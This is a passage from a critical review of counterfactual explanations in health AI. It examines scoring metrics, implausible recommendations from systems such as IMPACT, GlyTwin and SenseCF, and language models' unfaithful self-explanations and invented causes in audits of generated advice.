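The symbol $\mathbf{1}[\ldots]$ equals 1 if the statement in brackets is true and 0 otherwise. Distance is the straight-line distance between the two sets of values, computed after putting all features on a common scale. Sparsity counts the features that differ, so a lower score is better.

Validity depends on which patients $N$ includes. Lenatti and colleagues report a validity of 100% in their work on diabetes prevention. Their program found counterfactuals for 882 of 1,361 high-risk patients, and all 882 got the wanted label. It found none for the other 479. Ahmed and colleagues count every patient, and by their definition the validity would be 65%. The 100% was also guaranteed in advance, because the program searched only the region that the classifier had already marked as low risk. About 17% of the real patients in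 that region went on to develop diabetes, compared with half of all patients in the sample.

Distance measures the size of a change, regardless of whether it helps or harms the patient, so a fall in HDL, the "good" cholesterol, adds as much distance as an equal rise. Sparsity counts how many features change, regardless of which ones they are. A proposal to double an insulin dose changes one feature and gets the best possible score, while advice to eat slightly less, walk slightly more and go to bed earlier gets a worse score of 3.

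Most health papers define plausibility as the share of counterfactuals whose values all lie within the range of the data:

$$\text{plausibility}=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\mathbf{1}\big[\min\nolimits_k\le x'_{ik}\le\max\nolimits_k\ \text{for every feature }k\big]$$

Here $\min_k$ and $\max_k$ are the lowest and highest recorded values of feature $k$. The combination of a BMI of 45, a resting heart rate of 45 and 20,000 steps a day would pass if the data included one very heavy patient and one marathon runner. The range also includes the values of the sickest people in the data, which nobody should aim for.

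Ahmed and colleagues use a stricter version, the average distance from the proposed values to the $m$ most similar real records $z_i^{(1)},\ldots,z_i^{(m)}$:

$$\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\frac{1}{m}\sum_{j=1}^{m}\lVert x'_i-z_i^{(j)}\rVert_2$$

This kind of score would catch the heavy marathon runner, but a proposal can score well by resembling real people even if it is far from the person who asked. On criminal-justice records with a linear model, the generator with the best score of this kind proposed changes about ten times as large as those from the method of Wachter and colleagues. No generator was best on every score, and none of the datasets was medical.

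### A smoker with almost no risk of stroke

Recommendations from IMPACT, the system that searches for values that lower the risk of several diseases at once, can score well and still be far from good advice. Mohanty and colleagues ran IMPACT for a 32-year-old unmarried man in private employment, aiming to lower his risk of stroke and diabetes. They print six sets of recommended values, three of which appear here.

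| | Set A | Set B | Set C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Smoking | smokes | smokes | smokes |
| Hypertension | yes | yes | yes |
| Heart disease | yes | yes | yes |
| Average glucose | 94.451 | 93.174 | 93.982 |
| BMI | 20.541 | 20.682 | 20.545 |
| Skin-fold thickness | 44 | 15 | 44 |
| Insulin | 677.060 | 669.821 | 682.423 |
| Family-history score for diabetes | 1.747 | 1.777 | 1.838 |
| Predicted stroke risk | 0.00000876 | 0.00001219 | 0.00000876 |
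| Predicted diabetes risk | 0.00010403 | 0.00004284 | 0.00010403 |

The lowest stroke risk in the table is about 1 in 114,000, for a smoker with high blood pressure and heart disease.

The paper lists only age, sex, marital status and type of work as fixed for this man. It lists smoking, hypertension and heart disease as features users may choose to change, yet all six sets contain all three. If the program could change them, it selected smoking and heart disease for someone who wanted to avoid a stroke. If somebody had fixed them without listing them, the system predicted a negligible risk for a smoker with heart disease without suggesting that he quit. The family-history score isn't on the fixed list either, although nobody can change how many of their relatives have diabetes.

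The insulin values are even stranger. The diabetes data match, in size and features, the records of 768 women of Pima heritage that Wachter and colleagues used, so the diabetes model learned only from women and then scored a man. Those records give insulin two hours after a glucose drink. Laboratories commonly treat about 16 to 166 microunits per millilitre as normal at that point, though ranges vary, so the printed value of 680 is roughly four times the upper limit. Insulin that high usually means that the body responds poorly to it, which is often a step towards type 2 diabetes. The printed value has no unit, so a patient who injects insulin could mistake it for a dose, and 680 units could kill. The value still passes the range test for plausibility because the highest insulin reading in the Pima data is 846.

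#### How the optimiser gets there

As the paper describes it, IMPACT's objective consists only of the two predicted risks. Unlike the formula of Wachter and colleagues, it has no penalty for distance from the patient's actual values, so the program searches everything within the permitted bounds for the values that give the lowest predicted risks. The bounds are wide. For a user with a BMI of 20.1, they ran from 10.3, which few people would survive, to 29.9.

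Both risk models are large collections of decision trees. Each tree applies a few yes-or-no tests to the patient's data, such as whether insulin is above 600, and raises or lowers the risk score according to the results. If the training data include only three people with insulin above 600, and none of them has diabetes, a tree can learn to lower the score for high insulin. This does little harm in ordinary use, because almost nobody has such a reading. But an optimiser tries thousands of combinations of values and keeps those with the lowest scores, so it tends to choose combinations that are rare in the data and that the model wrongly scores as low-risk.

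Something similar could explain the smoking. Strokes are rare at 32, and a stroke model can predict a tiny risk for a young man whether or not he smokes. Quitting would then not improve the optimiser's result.

The printed predictions are consistent with this account. Sets A and C differ in insulin, glucose, BMI and family history, but their predicted risks agree to eight decimal places. This can happen because trees give the same prediction for every value between two cut-off points, so the decimals in "677.060" are meaningless even as inputs to the model.

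The stroke dataset is also too small to support a risk estimate of 1 in 114,000. It has 5,110 records, and even if all of them had come from people exactly like this man, and none of those people had suffered a stroke, the true risk could still plausibly have been as high as 1 in 1,700.

The error figures that Mohanty and colleagues report for the stroke model imply that about half of the test records came from people who had had a stroke, compared with about 5% in the public dataset. The mean squared error is 0.020 and the $R^2$ is 0.920. Since $R^2$ is 1 minus the error divided by the variance of the outcome, that variance must have been 0.020/0.080 = 0.25, and a yes-or-no outcome has a variance of 0.25 only if it is split evenly. Balancing records in this way is common and can help a model learn. But if the training records were balanced too, the model's output is not an estimate of anyone's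 risk in an ordinary population.

#### What the reviewers asked

In PeerJ's *Review History* for the article, two reviewers and an editor asked for a diagram of the model, an explanation of how the system combines data from different devices and fills gaps, the formula for the optimiser's penalty, tests with parts of the system removed, and p-values. In the second round, the editor asked for a consistent number of decimal places in the tables. The reviewers and editor did not mention the smoking, the heart disease or the insulin in the published comments.

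Some of the requested additions don't help much. The published penalty compares the two predicted risks and discourages lowering one at the expense of the other. According to the paper, this keeps the recommendations "clinically meaningful", but the penalty contains no clinical information. In one of the new tests, removing the database queries lowered the stroke model's accuracy from 98.0% to 95.4%. The queries only fetch and store information for the conversation with the user, so it is hard to see how they could affect the accuracy of an already trained model.

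### Language models as generators

Language models are trained on a great deal of text about health, which might help them avoid proposals like these. In *SenseCF*, Soumma, Arefeen and colleagues (2025) tested this by asking GPT-4o to write counterfactuals. They gave it a person's feature values, the unwanted prediction and the features that must stay fixed, and asked for the smallest change that would reverse the prediction. A second version of the prompt also included a few examples of people with the wanted outcome. Their 2026 extension, *Counterfactual Modeling With Fine-Tuned LLMs for Health Intervention Design*, adds two smaller open models, Llama-3.1-8B and BioMistral-7B, both as released and after further training on the task.

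The main data come from AI-READI, a project that recruited 1,067 people with and without type 2 diabetes at three American sites. Participants wore a glucose sensor and a Garmin activity tracker for ten days. The researchers divided the recordings into two-hour windows and calculated features such as average glucose, steps and the share of the night spent in each stage of sleep. They put all of each person's data in either the training set or the test set, which prevents a model from scoring well by recognising individuals.

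The outcome was "high stress", meaning a daily average above 75 on the tracker's own stress score, which it derives from variation in heart rate. A counterfactual in this study is therefore valid if a classifier predicts a lower reading on the wristband. The neural network in the 2026 study classified about 72% of samples correctly.

These are the scores listed for the moderate-stress class:

| Generator | Validity | Distance | Features changed | Plausibility |
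|---|---|---|---|---|
| DiCE | 0.67 | 0.20 | 2.27 | 100% |
| CFNOW | 0.85 | 0.10 | 2.90 | 100% |
| NICE | 0.44 | 0.02 | 1.12 | 33% |
| GPT-4, no examples | 0.91 | 1.10 | 3.60 | 85% |
| GPT-4, a few examples | 0.99 | 1.20 | 4.40 | 99% |
| Llama, as released | 0.62 | 1.60 | 4.60 | 91% |
| Llama, further trained | 0.99 | 0.41 | 1.80 | 99% |

CFNOW searches step by step for a nearby point with a different prediction. NICE copies values from the most similar real record that has the desired prediction.

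GPT-4 with examples reversed nearly every prediction, but its proposed changes were six times as far from the original data as DiCE's, and larger changes are more likely to reverse a prediction. The result for Llama with further training is more impressive, since it matched GPT-4's validity with about a third of the distance and fewer than two changed features. Its distance was still twice DiCE's in this part of the test. For the other class, Llama's distance was smaller than DiCE's, at 0.20 compared with 0.41.

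The labels on the CFNOW and NICE rows may be swapped. *SenseCF* prints the same numbers with the two names reversed, so one of the papers has mislabelled them. The 2025 labels look more likely to be right, because NICE takes its values from real records. It should hardly ever leave the range of the data, so a plausibility of 33% makes little sense for it.

In the earlier paper's test on heart-disease records, Soumma and colleagues used nine features and allowed changes to five of them. But GPT-4o, when given no examples, changed an average of 7.9 features. Either it altered features that should have stayed fixed, or the software counted some features more than once.

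#### An 81-year-old's sleep and glucose

Both papers give the same example. An 81-year-old with a stress score of 85.25 had 30.1% deep sleep, 15.4% REM sleep (the stage with the most vivid dreams), an average glucose of 210.8 mg/dL and 5.95 steps. Glucose was in the target range 12.5% of the time. The language model proposed raising deep sleep to 35% and REM sleep to 20%, and lowering glucose to 180 mg/dL. The papers call these changes "clinically actionable".

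The example describes 30.1% deep sleep as low. Adults typically spend about 10% to 25% of the night in deep sleep, and the share tends to fall with age, so this person already had an unusually large amount, if the tracker was right. People also cannot choose their sleep stages. The shares must add up to 100%, so 9.5 percentage points would have to come from light sleep or time awake, which the proposal doesn't mention. The example is an awkward choice because the 2026 paper criticises DiCE and CFNOW for altering sleep stages and praises the further-trained Llama for mostly leaving them alone. The proposal also leaves the step count, the only direct measure of behaviour, at about six.

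The glucose target is easier to defend. A long-term average of 180 mg/dL corresponds to about 7.9% on HbA1c, the standard three-month blood test. American Diabetes Association guidance suggests staying below 8% for older adults with several illnesses, and below 7.0% to 7.5% for those in good health. So 180 would suit some 81-year-olds and be too lax for others. However, the 210.8 is a two-hour average that might have followed lunch, and doctors don't normally set treatment targets from a single afternoon's readings.

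The same guidance puts at least as much emphasis on avoiding glucose that is too low, which can cause falls, confusion and loss of consciousness. For frail people who wear a sensor, it recommends spending at least half the time between 70 and 180 mg/dL and less than 1% below 70. The study's features include a count of high-glucose events but not of low ones. They also include medication, which the generator must keep fixed. But for someone on insulin, the example's "tighter glucose management" could easily mean a larger dose. Whether the advice is safe depends on which drugs this person takes, and the printed example doesn't list them.

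Most of the 2026 paper's results concern a different use of counterfactuals, as extra training data. After the researchers removed half the records of one or both classes, adding counterfactuals from the further-trained Llama improved the classifier's F1 score, a measure of accuracy, by about 20% on average. This improvement does not show that a person should follow the proposed changes. The paper acknowledges that some of them may be clinically unachievable and leaves review by physicians to future work.

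### Restricting changes to meals and insulin

*GlyTwin* (Arefeen, Khamesian and colleagues, 2025) limits the search to decisions around a meal. The system is for people with type 1 diabetes, whose bodies make almost no insulin. It can propose changes to the amount of carbohydrate, the insulin dose, the time between the dose and the meal, and the glucose level at which the person starts to eat. Age, sex, HbA1c and the pump's background insulin stay fixed.

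The program moves in steps of 5 grams of carbohydrate, half a unit of insulin, 5 minutes, or 10 mg/dL of glucose. In each round it tries a step in each feature and measures how much the predicted probability of normal glucose changes. It adds weights for what the patient and the doctor would prefer to change, takes a step in the feature with the highest total, and repeats until the probability reaches 60%. Each person has their own upper and lower limits. For a 69-year-old woman whose glucose went too high after a meal, it proposed eating 10 grams less carbohydrate and waiting for her glucose to drop before starting. A person could do this, and it needs much less translation than "insulin 677.060".

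The data cover about 26 days for each of 50 people with automated insulin pumps and include 2,672 meals after cleaning. Arefeen and colleagues tested the proposals in three ways, none of which used the classifier that had guided the search.

| Test | GlyTwin | DiCE | NICE | CFNOW |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A second classifier predicts normal glucose | 0.858 | 0.852 | 0.785 | 0.702 |
| A simulator of the body keeps glucose in range | 0.900 | 0.862 | 0.838 | 0.769 |
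| Similar past meals ended with normal glucose | 0.873 | 0.831 | 0.838 | 0.557 |
| Features changed | 2.57 | 1.67 | 1.65 | 2.23 |

Testing with a separate model is an improvement, because proposals that only exploit one classifier's mistakes should do worse on another. Unlike record-based tests, the simulator calculates how insulin and food act over time. However, GlyTwin's lead over DiCE is small, and GlyTwin changes more features. DiCE never changed a fixed feature in this test, while CFNOW, which had no such restriction, mostly changed HbA1c. Choosing sensible features seems to have mattered more than the search method.

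The abstract describes the result for similar past meals as "87.3% effectiveness in preventing hyperglycemia". The test finds the seven past meals most like the proposed one and checks how they turned out. It does not try the proposed change on patients, so it leaves open whether changing the dose would have produced the same outcome. The average also hides a weaker result for people aged 40 to 47, for whom the second classifier accepted only 48% of the proposals across 27 test meals.

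A search restricted to behaviour can still propose unsafe changes. Insulin is the clearest case, because too much can cause dangerously low glucose within hours. GlyTwin's classifier has only two outcomes, high and normal, so it can't penalise a dose that pushes glucose too low. The simulator does check for low glucose, and about one proposal in ten failed to keep glucose in range. The system also doesn't account for maximum doses, the minimum time between doses or insulin still active from earlier doses. An insulin pump or a doctor would check all of these before allowing another unit.

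The timing advice also has a weakness, because the pumps recorded when people took insulin but not when they ate. Arefeen and colleagues estimated each mealtime by going back 72 minutes from the glucose peak, but the study that figure came from gives a spread of 23 minutes either way. That much uncertainty about when a meal began leaves little basis for advice to move a dose by 5 minutes. In 23 of 130 test cases the system proposed taking the insulin later, mostly where people had taken several doses close together. Arefeen and colleagues suspect that this avoids a build-up of insulin, and they offer a version that only moves the dose earlier.

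They say that no patient has tried the proposals. They plan to have specialists review proposals on recorded data, then to run a small supervised pilot, and then a controlled trial.

### Changes that are large enough to matter

Lenatti and colleagues shrank the low-risk region in their diabetes-prevention method because small changes may achieve little. They used Canadian primary-care records of 2,791 people who developed type 2 diabetes and 2,791 who did not. The program keeps age and sex fixed and picks the nearest of 10,000 points spread through the low-risk region. It proposes changes to fasting glucose, BMI, blood pressure and four blood fats, which are bodily measurements rather than behaviours.

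One example was a 55-year-old man with a BMI of 44.1 and a systolic blood pressure (the higher of the two readings) of 157. His proposed targets were 40 and 134. Three of the seven clinicians moderately disagreed with the proposal, mainly because a BMI of 40 is still severe obesity. The paper's defense is that the target is a 9% reduction in BMI and achievable fairly soon. The survey hadn't given a time frame, so the clinicians and the researchers may have assumed different ones.

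In the other printed example, a 63-year-old woman's targets included lower glucose, weight and blood pressure, but also a fall in HDL cholesterol from 1.1 to 0.8 mmol/L. The paper gives the optimal level for women as above 1.3. All seven clinicians agreed that the targets were reasonable, though they probably shouldn't have, and only two named HDL among the features that had mattered to their judgements. A reviewer can approve a bad target when it comes with six sensible ones, so expert approval of a set doesn't guarantee that every target in it is good.

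Similar cases don't show up in the averages. Among women without hypertension, the median change in BMI was almost zero, but the middle half of the changes ranged from a loss of 3.64 points to a gain of 3.08. At least a quarter of these women therefore got a target that would require someone 1.65 metres tall to gain about 8 kilograms or more. Some may have been underweight, but the method has no rule against giving the same target to someone who wasn't. The program could also, in principle, give a patient without hypertension a counterfactual with hypertension.

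The clinicians also doubted whether some of the proposed changes would suit every patient. Patients with limited mobility may be unable to exercise enough to meet their targets. Metformin, a drug that lowers glucose, is unsuitable for some people with kidney, liver or heart disease. A patient with very high LDL cholesterol may need to address the risk of a heart attack before diabetes, and a generator built around a single disease cannot take that into account.

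### Changes that take time

All these methods replace one set of numbers with another, as if the change happened at once. *Counterfactual Explanations for Time Series Should be Human-Centered and Temporally Coherent* (Chukwu, Schouten and colleagues, 2025) argues that advice has to follow the order of events. Its example is an app for people with type 2 diabetes. Eating less carbohydrate at one moment changes glucose at the next, which changes what the person should do afterwards. A generator that edits a whole glucose curve can lower the values at noon, one o'clock and two o'clock as though these were separate choices. The paper's alternative, like causal recourse, would change one action and work out its effects before making a new prediction.

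They also tested how well counterfactuals survive small disturbances, which matters because nobody follows advice exactly. They took heartbeat recordings, used four existing methods to produce counterfactual versions, and added random noise to both. With noise at 0.4 times the normal variation of the signal, the validity of counterfactuals from two of the methods fell below 40%. The classifier still labelled more than 65% of the original recordings correctly with three times as much noise. The likely reason is that the search stops soon after crossing the boundary, so a small push sends the result back. (Retraining the risk model can have the same effect by moving the boundary.)

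One method, CoMTE, was more robust because it copies large parts of a real recording from the other class, but this required a much bigger change. The test has limited relevance to advice, because patients can't edit their own heartbeats and random noise only roughly approximates the way people miss their targets. But the same problem applies to behaviour. If a target is exactly on the threshold and a patient reaches it on average, with good and bad weeks equally common, the label will be "high risk" about half the time.

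### When the language model makes the prediction

Some people ask a chatbot, instead of using a risk model, whether they are at risk and what would have to change. The language model then both predicts the risk and proposes the changes. In *LLMs Don't Know Their Own Decision Boundaries*, Mayne, Kearns and colleagues (2025) tested whether a language model can describe its own behaviour in this situation.

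One of their three tasks was to predict heart disease from age, sex, systolic blood pressure and total cholesterol. They listed 1,936 combinations of these features, covering every value the task allowed, and asked each of seven language models for a prediction on every one. This revealed exactly where each model switched from "disease" to "no disease". They then asked the model to revise each case so that its own answer would change, and submitted the revised case in a fresh conversation. For revisions that did change the answer, they measured the excess distance,

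$$ED_i = d(x_i,x'_i)-d(x_i,x^{\min}_i)$$

where $x^{\min}_i$ is the nearest case that would have changed the answer. The scale runs from 0 to 1, and 1 is the full span of the data.

With no further instructions, the models usually proposed changes that altered their answers, but the changes were much larger than necessary. OpenAI's o3 succeeded every time, with an average excess distance of 0.50 on the heart-disease task. In about a third of those cases, it chose the most extreme values available. When the researchers asked for the smallest possible change, o3's success rate fell to around 40%. Across the seven models, 10% to 19% of the heart-disease answers matched the smallest change that would have worked.

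Both errors could mislead a patient. Suppose a chatbot's prediction would switch from disease to no disease at a blood pressure of 128. If the chatbot gives a target of 110, the patient may ask for more medication than even its own prediction would justify. If it gives 133, the patient can reach the target and the chatbot will still predict disease.

Poor arithmetic doesn't explain the failures, since o3 picked the closest of four cases correctly in all 1,000 trials of a separate test. Inconsistent predictions don't explain them either. When the researchers reworded one prediction task 50 times for Llama 3.3, 91% of its failed revisions failed under every wording. In the 30 reasoning traces they read from DeepSeek-R1 70B, the model compared distances competently but wrote about some external model's boundary, without trying to work out what it would itself predict. Telling it to do so raised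 its success rate only from 21% to 23%.

Larger models may do better. *An Empirical Study of Counterfactual Self-Explanations in LLMs* (Kalyvas, Filandrianos and colleagues, 2026) tested ten models from two families on film reviews and on whether one sentence follows from another. With each doubling of model size, the share of edits that changed the model's own answer rose by about 12 percentage points. Mayne and colleagues had found no clear link between performance and general ability. The tasks may explain the difference, because a model can reverse a film review by replacing "terrible" with "wonderful", without having to find a numerical boundary. Neither study included the strongest models of late 2026, so the exact failure rates are probably out of date.

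Kalyvas and colleagues also found that a more convincing explanation can be less faithful to the model. When they asked a model to identify the key evidence before editing it, the edits became smaller and closer to what human annotators marked as important, but they changed the model's answer less often. A clinician who judged these explanations by how reasonable they sounded would tend to prefer the less faithful ones.

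An agent can check whether a proposed change alters the prediction by submitting the changed values in a new conversation, as the researchers did, rather than relying on the language model's explanation of itself. With only four features, it could even map the model's whole decision boundary in advance and look up the smallest change that would alter the prediction. That would correct the explanation of the chatbot's prediction, but the prediction would still be a language model's estimate about heart disease from four numbers.

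## Audits of what the language model adds when it writes the advice

Suppose a generator finds a reasonable counterfactual for the invented patient: a resting heart rate of 76 instead of 80, a BMI of 30 instead of 31, and 5,000 steps a day instead of 4,000. Together these changes lower the predicted risk from 59% to 49%. A language model has to turn these numbers into a message the patient can follow, and it can make several kinds of error.

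| Error | Example | What is wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong value or direction | "Aim for a heart rate of 78" | With the other two changes, the risk is still 51% |
| Omitted condition | "Walk 5,000 steps and get your heart rate to 76" | Without the weight loss, the risk is still 51% |
| Invented cause | "Your heart rate is high because of stress" | Nobody measured stress |
| Unsupported intervention | "Give up coffee to reach 76" | Nothing in the data links coffee to this patient's heart rate |
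| Missed contraindication | "Start with a brisk uphill walk" | The patient gets chest pain on hills |

A program can catch a wrong number or a missing change by comparing the message with the generator's output. That comparison can't verify the stress, the coffee or the hill, because the generator's output doesn't mention them.

### One counterfactual becomes two tips

*Using LLMs for Explaining Sets of Counterfactual Examples to Final Users* introduced the method of giving a language model a whole set of counterfactuals and asking for advice, and tested it on income data. GPT-4o received up to five counterfactuals from DiCE and listed the main reasons for the changed prediction. It then wrote a short program to count how many counterfactuals contained each reason, and wrote advice that gave more weight to the reasons that appeared more often.

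In the paper's example, the classifier predicted that a married 41-year-old man in a blue-collar job earned less than $50,000 a year. One of his five counterfactuals made him both divorced and a professional. GPT-4o split this into two rules: that divorce goes with a higher income even in the same occupation, and that a professional job does so even with the same marital status. Both rules misdescribe the counterfactual, which changed the two features together. The counting program didn't expose the mistake because it counted each change separately and found each once. The final advice repeated the claim about divorce, but added that changing one's marital status is not a practical recommendation. GPT-4o also left out of its rules another counterfactual's change to the man's sex.

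The same mistake is easy to make with health advice. Walking more, losing a little weight or lowering their heart rate would each, alone, leave the invented patient's risk between 54% and 57%. A message that offers a choice between these changes is therefore misleading, even though it sounds helpful.

To check the advice, the researchers gave GPT-4o the original profile and the advice, asked it to write a new profile, and submitted that to the classifier. The new profile got the higher-income prediction in 72% to 93% of cases, depending on the prompt and the number of counterfactuals. These rates are weaker evidence for the advice than they appear, because the experiment didn't test how often GPT-4o would write a successful profile without it. GPT-4o might have done so anyway, since it has already learned that people with degrees tend to earn more. A health version would need this comparison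 even more, since any language model has learned that exercise and weight loss usually lower a predicted risk.

### Extracting the claims and comparing them

A more direct check is to extract each claim from the text and compare it with the source. He and Martens (2026), in *An Agentic Approach to Generating XAI-Narratives*, built a system that does this and then has the language model correct its own text. Their source was a table from SHAP, a method that calculates how much each feature raised or lowered a prediction. The table does not show which changes would reverse the prediction.

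The process has four steps:

1. A language model, the "Narrator", writes up to ten sentences about the four features that contributed most to a prediction.
2. A second call to a language model reads only the text and some background, and records three things for each feature: its rank in importance, its sign (whether it raised or lowered the prediction) and its value, if the text gives a number.
3. Ordinary code compares these entries with the SHAP table and lists the mismatches.
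4. The Narrator receives the list and revises the text. In some versions of the system, a "Critic" also tells it what the correct entries are.

The system repeats the last three steps until it finds no mismatch or reaches a limit on the number of rounds. Accuracy for rank, sign or value is

$$\text{accuracy}=\frac{1}{Mn}\sum_{i=1}^{M}\sum_{j=0}^{n-1}a_{ij}$$

where $M$ is the number of texts, $n$ is the number of features in each, and $a_{ij}$ is 1 if the entry matches the table and 0 if it doesn't. A missing entry also counts as 1, so a text that avoids numbers cannot get a value wrong.

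He and Martens tested the system on 100 predictions from five datasets, including one on diabetes and one on stroke. In the starting texts, 17 of 400 features had the wrong sign and 4 had the wrong value. Mistakes in the order of importance were more common. About 30 of the 100 texts contained at least one error. This probably overstates the usual rate, because the researchers chose to start from the worst of four batches. With Claude Sonnet 4.5 in every role and no Critic, the number of texts with errors fell from 30 to 6 after one revision and to 3 after two.

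Adding an agent that suggested smoother wording undid most of this improvement, and 28 texts still had errors after two revisions. For example, the agent proposed grouping all the favourable factors, which changed their apparent order of importance. Sometimes it suggested reversing a feature's effect to fit common sense. The Narrator could also make that mistake unprompted. In one case, the SHAP table showed that a lack of family support had raised a student's predicted chance of passing, but the Narrator wrote that it had lowered the chance.

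Many of the remaining "errors" were false alarms, in which the extracting model had misread a correct text. Missed errors are worse because they reach the patient, while a false alarm only leads to another revision. He and Martens did not look for missed errors, partly because an earlier validation of the extraction method had found none. When they had five different models extract the claims and vote, most versions of the system improved, but DeepSeek-V3.2 generally did better alone, since the weaker models could outvote it.

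#### What would change for counterfactuals

The same procedure could check advice based on a counterfactual, with some changes. Rank has no equivalent, because every change in a counterfactual is part of the same package. The check should instead ask whether the package is complete. Let $x$ be the patient's actual values, $x'$ the counterfactual, $S$ the set of features that differ between them, and $f$ the risk model. From the text, the extracting model would record the set of features that the patient should change, $\hat{S}$, and the target values, $\hat{x}$, with unmentioned features left at their actual values. The text would pass if

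$$\hat{S}=S,\qquad \text{sign}(\hat{x}_k-x_k)=\text{sign}(x'_k-x_k)\ \text{for every }k\in S,\qquad f(\hat{x})=y^*$$

where $y^*$ is the wanted prediction. The first condition catches an omitted or added change, and the second catches a wrong direction. The third runs the stated targets through the risk model, which allows harmless rounding but rejects a heart rate of 78 for the invented patient.

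The extracting model would also have to record whether the text presents the changes as a package or as alternatives, so that the program could test each alternative separately. This would have caught the mistake about divorce. A missing number should count as a failure, at least where the size of the change matters, because "walk a bit more" might mean 200 steps. He and Martens tested only SHAP tables, so their error rates may not carry over to counterfactual explanations.

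Even a perfect version of this check would miss the invented stress. He and Martens do extract the reason that the text gives for each feature's effect, but they don't use it in the comparison. One of their football examples attributes a team's 22 fouls to a probable lack of discipline. The table contains the number of fouls but nothing about discipline, and this reason doesn't affect the faithfulness score.

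### Causes that nobody measured

In *Causal Stories from Sensor Traces*, Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) audited this kind of addition. They used phone, wearable and questionnaire data from American college students in three research datasets, and selected days on which a student's activity, sleep or mood was at least one standard deviation below that student's recent average. They gave three small language models (Llama-3.2-3B, Qwen-2.5-7B and GPT-5-nano) the data for the three days ending on the unusual day and asked for an explanation.

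The researchers varied the amount of data. The smallest set covered activity, sleep and mood, a larger one added signals such as phone use, and the largest also included context such as location or the academic calendar. They also compared two prompts. An "open" prompt asked what might have caused the unusual day. A "bounded" prompt also told the model to keep to the listed evidence, mention missing data, separate observations from inferences and express uncertainty. The models wrote 14,922 explanations in all.

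Claude Sonnet 4.6 then judged each explanation by answering 16 yes-or-no questions about ways in which it might go beyond the data. The overall score is the share of questions answered "yes". With the open prompt, the averages in the three datasets fell within these ranges:

| What the questions look for | Number of questions | Share answered "yes" |
|---|---|---|
| Unsupported causes or mechanisms | 3 | 30–39% |
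| Too much confidence | 3 | 23–26% |
| Unsupported conditions or states of mind | 3 | 17–22% |
| Ignored gaps in the data | 3 | 2–4% |
| Events in the wrong order | 4 | almost 0% |
| All questions | 16 | 14–17% |

An overall score of 14% to 17% means that a typical explanation went beyond the data in two or three of the 16 ways, not that only about one explanation in six had a problem. The models usually described the unusual day correctly and then added a cause, such as stress, fatigue or social withdrawal.

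The bounded prompt lowered the overall score to between 8% and 10%. GPT-5-nano's score fell most, from about 21% to 8%, while Qwen's hardly changed in one dataset. Giving the models more data lowered scores less reliably. In the dataset with students' deadlines and class schedules, the open-prompt score was about 17% however much data the models received. Zhu and colleagues suggest that such details supply material for a plausible story without showing that it is true. For example, a Thursday deadline makes "you slept badly because of stress" more believable, even if the actual cause was a noisy neighbour.

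The open prompt was a request for a possible cause, so the models' guesses are unsurprising. The scoring is also strict, since a statement that poor sleep "may suggest stress" can count as going beyond the data even though it is hedged. A good doctor might reasonably raise the same possibility, but would do so as a question and wait for the answer before recommending anything. A health agent that guesses stress may immediately recommend meditation to someone whose heart is racing because of an overactive thyroid.

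The scores are somewhat uncertain. Two of the researchers independently reviewed 100 explanations and agreed in only 75% of cases on whether an explanation contained any overreach. They agreed on 86% of the individual questions. These figures measure agreement between the two researchers, not between either of them and Claude. The three models were also far weaker than the best ones available in late 2026, so the pattern is more informative than the exact rates.

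### A feature that nobody knows how to change

The schizophrenia study, *LLM-based feature selection and counterfactual explanations applied to functional connectivity analysis*, gives the most extreme example of advice that a language model has to supply by itself.

The researchers used brain scans of 773 people with and without schizophrenia, from five datasets. They divided each brain into 90 regions and measured how similarly each pair of regions behaved over time, which gives 4,005 connections per person. A statistical method then selected a small number of connections, guided by a language model's estimates of which ones matter in schizophrenia. The researchers trained a classifier to distinguish patients from healthy people using only these connections, then used DiCE to search for changes that would make the classifier label a patient "healthy".

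For one patient, DiCE raised the connection between the left caudate and the right amygdala from −0.359 to 0.431 and lowered another from 0.282 to −0.681. Both connections changed sign, and if the values are ordinary correlations, which range from −1 to 1, the changes are large, though the paper describes such adjustments as slight. One or two changes were usually enough, which the paper presents as encouraging, but in two of the datasets the classifier used only four connections, so DiCE had few to choose from.

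The researchers gave GPT-5 the counterfactuals and asked it to explain in the simplest terms what steps the patient could take to move into the healthy category, and to rank the steps by likely effectiveness and feasibility if there were several. The input listed only connections between brain regions and contained no information about effectiveness or feasibility. A difference in these connections between patients and healthy people could be a cause of the illness, a consequence of it or an effect of medication.

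Checking signs and values would help little here, because GPT-5 could report every number correctly and still recommend anything. General advice such as sleeping regularly and staying in contact with a psychiatrist might well be good for the patient, but it would be equally good without the brain scan. Attaching it to a scan makes it look as if it were based on the patient's own measurements. The phrase "healthy category" is also risky, because a patient who believes they have reached it may stop taking antipsychotic medication.

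The researchers acknowledge that nobody has yet tied the recommendations to specific clinical interventions, and that the method suits exploratory research better than clinical use. They also found that the method could not reliably identify which connection was abnormal in an individual patient, which makes it hard to justify asking for steps a patient can take. The paper's conclusion still describes the recommendations as actionable.

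A simple test of how much the counterfactual contributes to such advice would be to reverse the direction of every change, so that the connection between the caudate and amygdala has to fall instead of rise, and prompt GPT-5 again. If the advice stayed the same, the counterfactual contributed nothing to it. If the advice changed, it would depend on a claim about which behaviour strengthens that connection and which weakens it. Either result would be a good reason not to show the advice to a patient.

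The opposite test changes a detail that should not affect the answer. In *Beyond Accuracy*, Deb Purkayastha, Bolla and Nandi (2026) added a sentence giving a patient's race and sex to 150 medical exam questions. Six language models' answers differed from their answers to the original questions in 20.3% of 5,400 comparisons. Some of these differences are probably artefacts, because the added sentence could describe a 45-year-old when the case was about a newborn. Still, a health agent's prompt normally includes the patient's age and sex, so developers should check whether the same counterfactual leads to different advice for different people without a medical reason.

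The prompt needs to let the agent return no advice for features with no known intervention, because the agent will always produce steps if the prompt requires them. With a fixed list of actions, the program could skip the translation step for any feature without an entry, and the agent could say that the measurement contributed to the prediction but that nobody knows how to change it safely.

### When faithful advice is unsafe

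The data supplied to a language model can be wrong or dangerous, as some generators' targets are. Telling the model to keep to the data to stop it inventing causes doesn't correct these problems, and a model that repeats the data accurately passes every test of faithfulness.

Mo, Venkatayogi and colleagues (2026), in *Faithfulness vs. Safety*, tested how far language models will follow bad medical evidence. They started with 203 questions that compare a treatment with an alternative, each accompanied by reports of real clinical trials. In both the question and the reports, they replaced the treatment with a made-up word, a real treatment for a different condition, an everyday object or a toxic substance. One altered item described a trial in which a ladder increased the use of HIV drugs. After exclusions, 809 altered items remained. The researchers called the altered evidence "counterfactual",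 though it is unrelated to counterfactual explanations.

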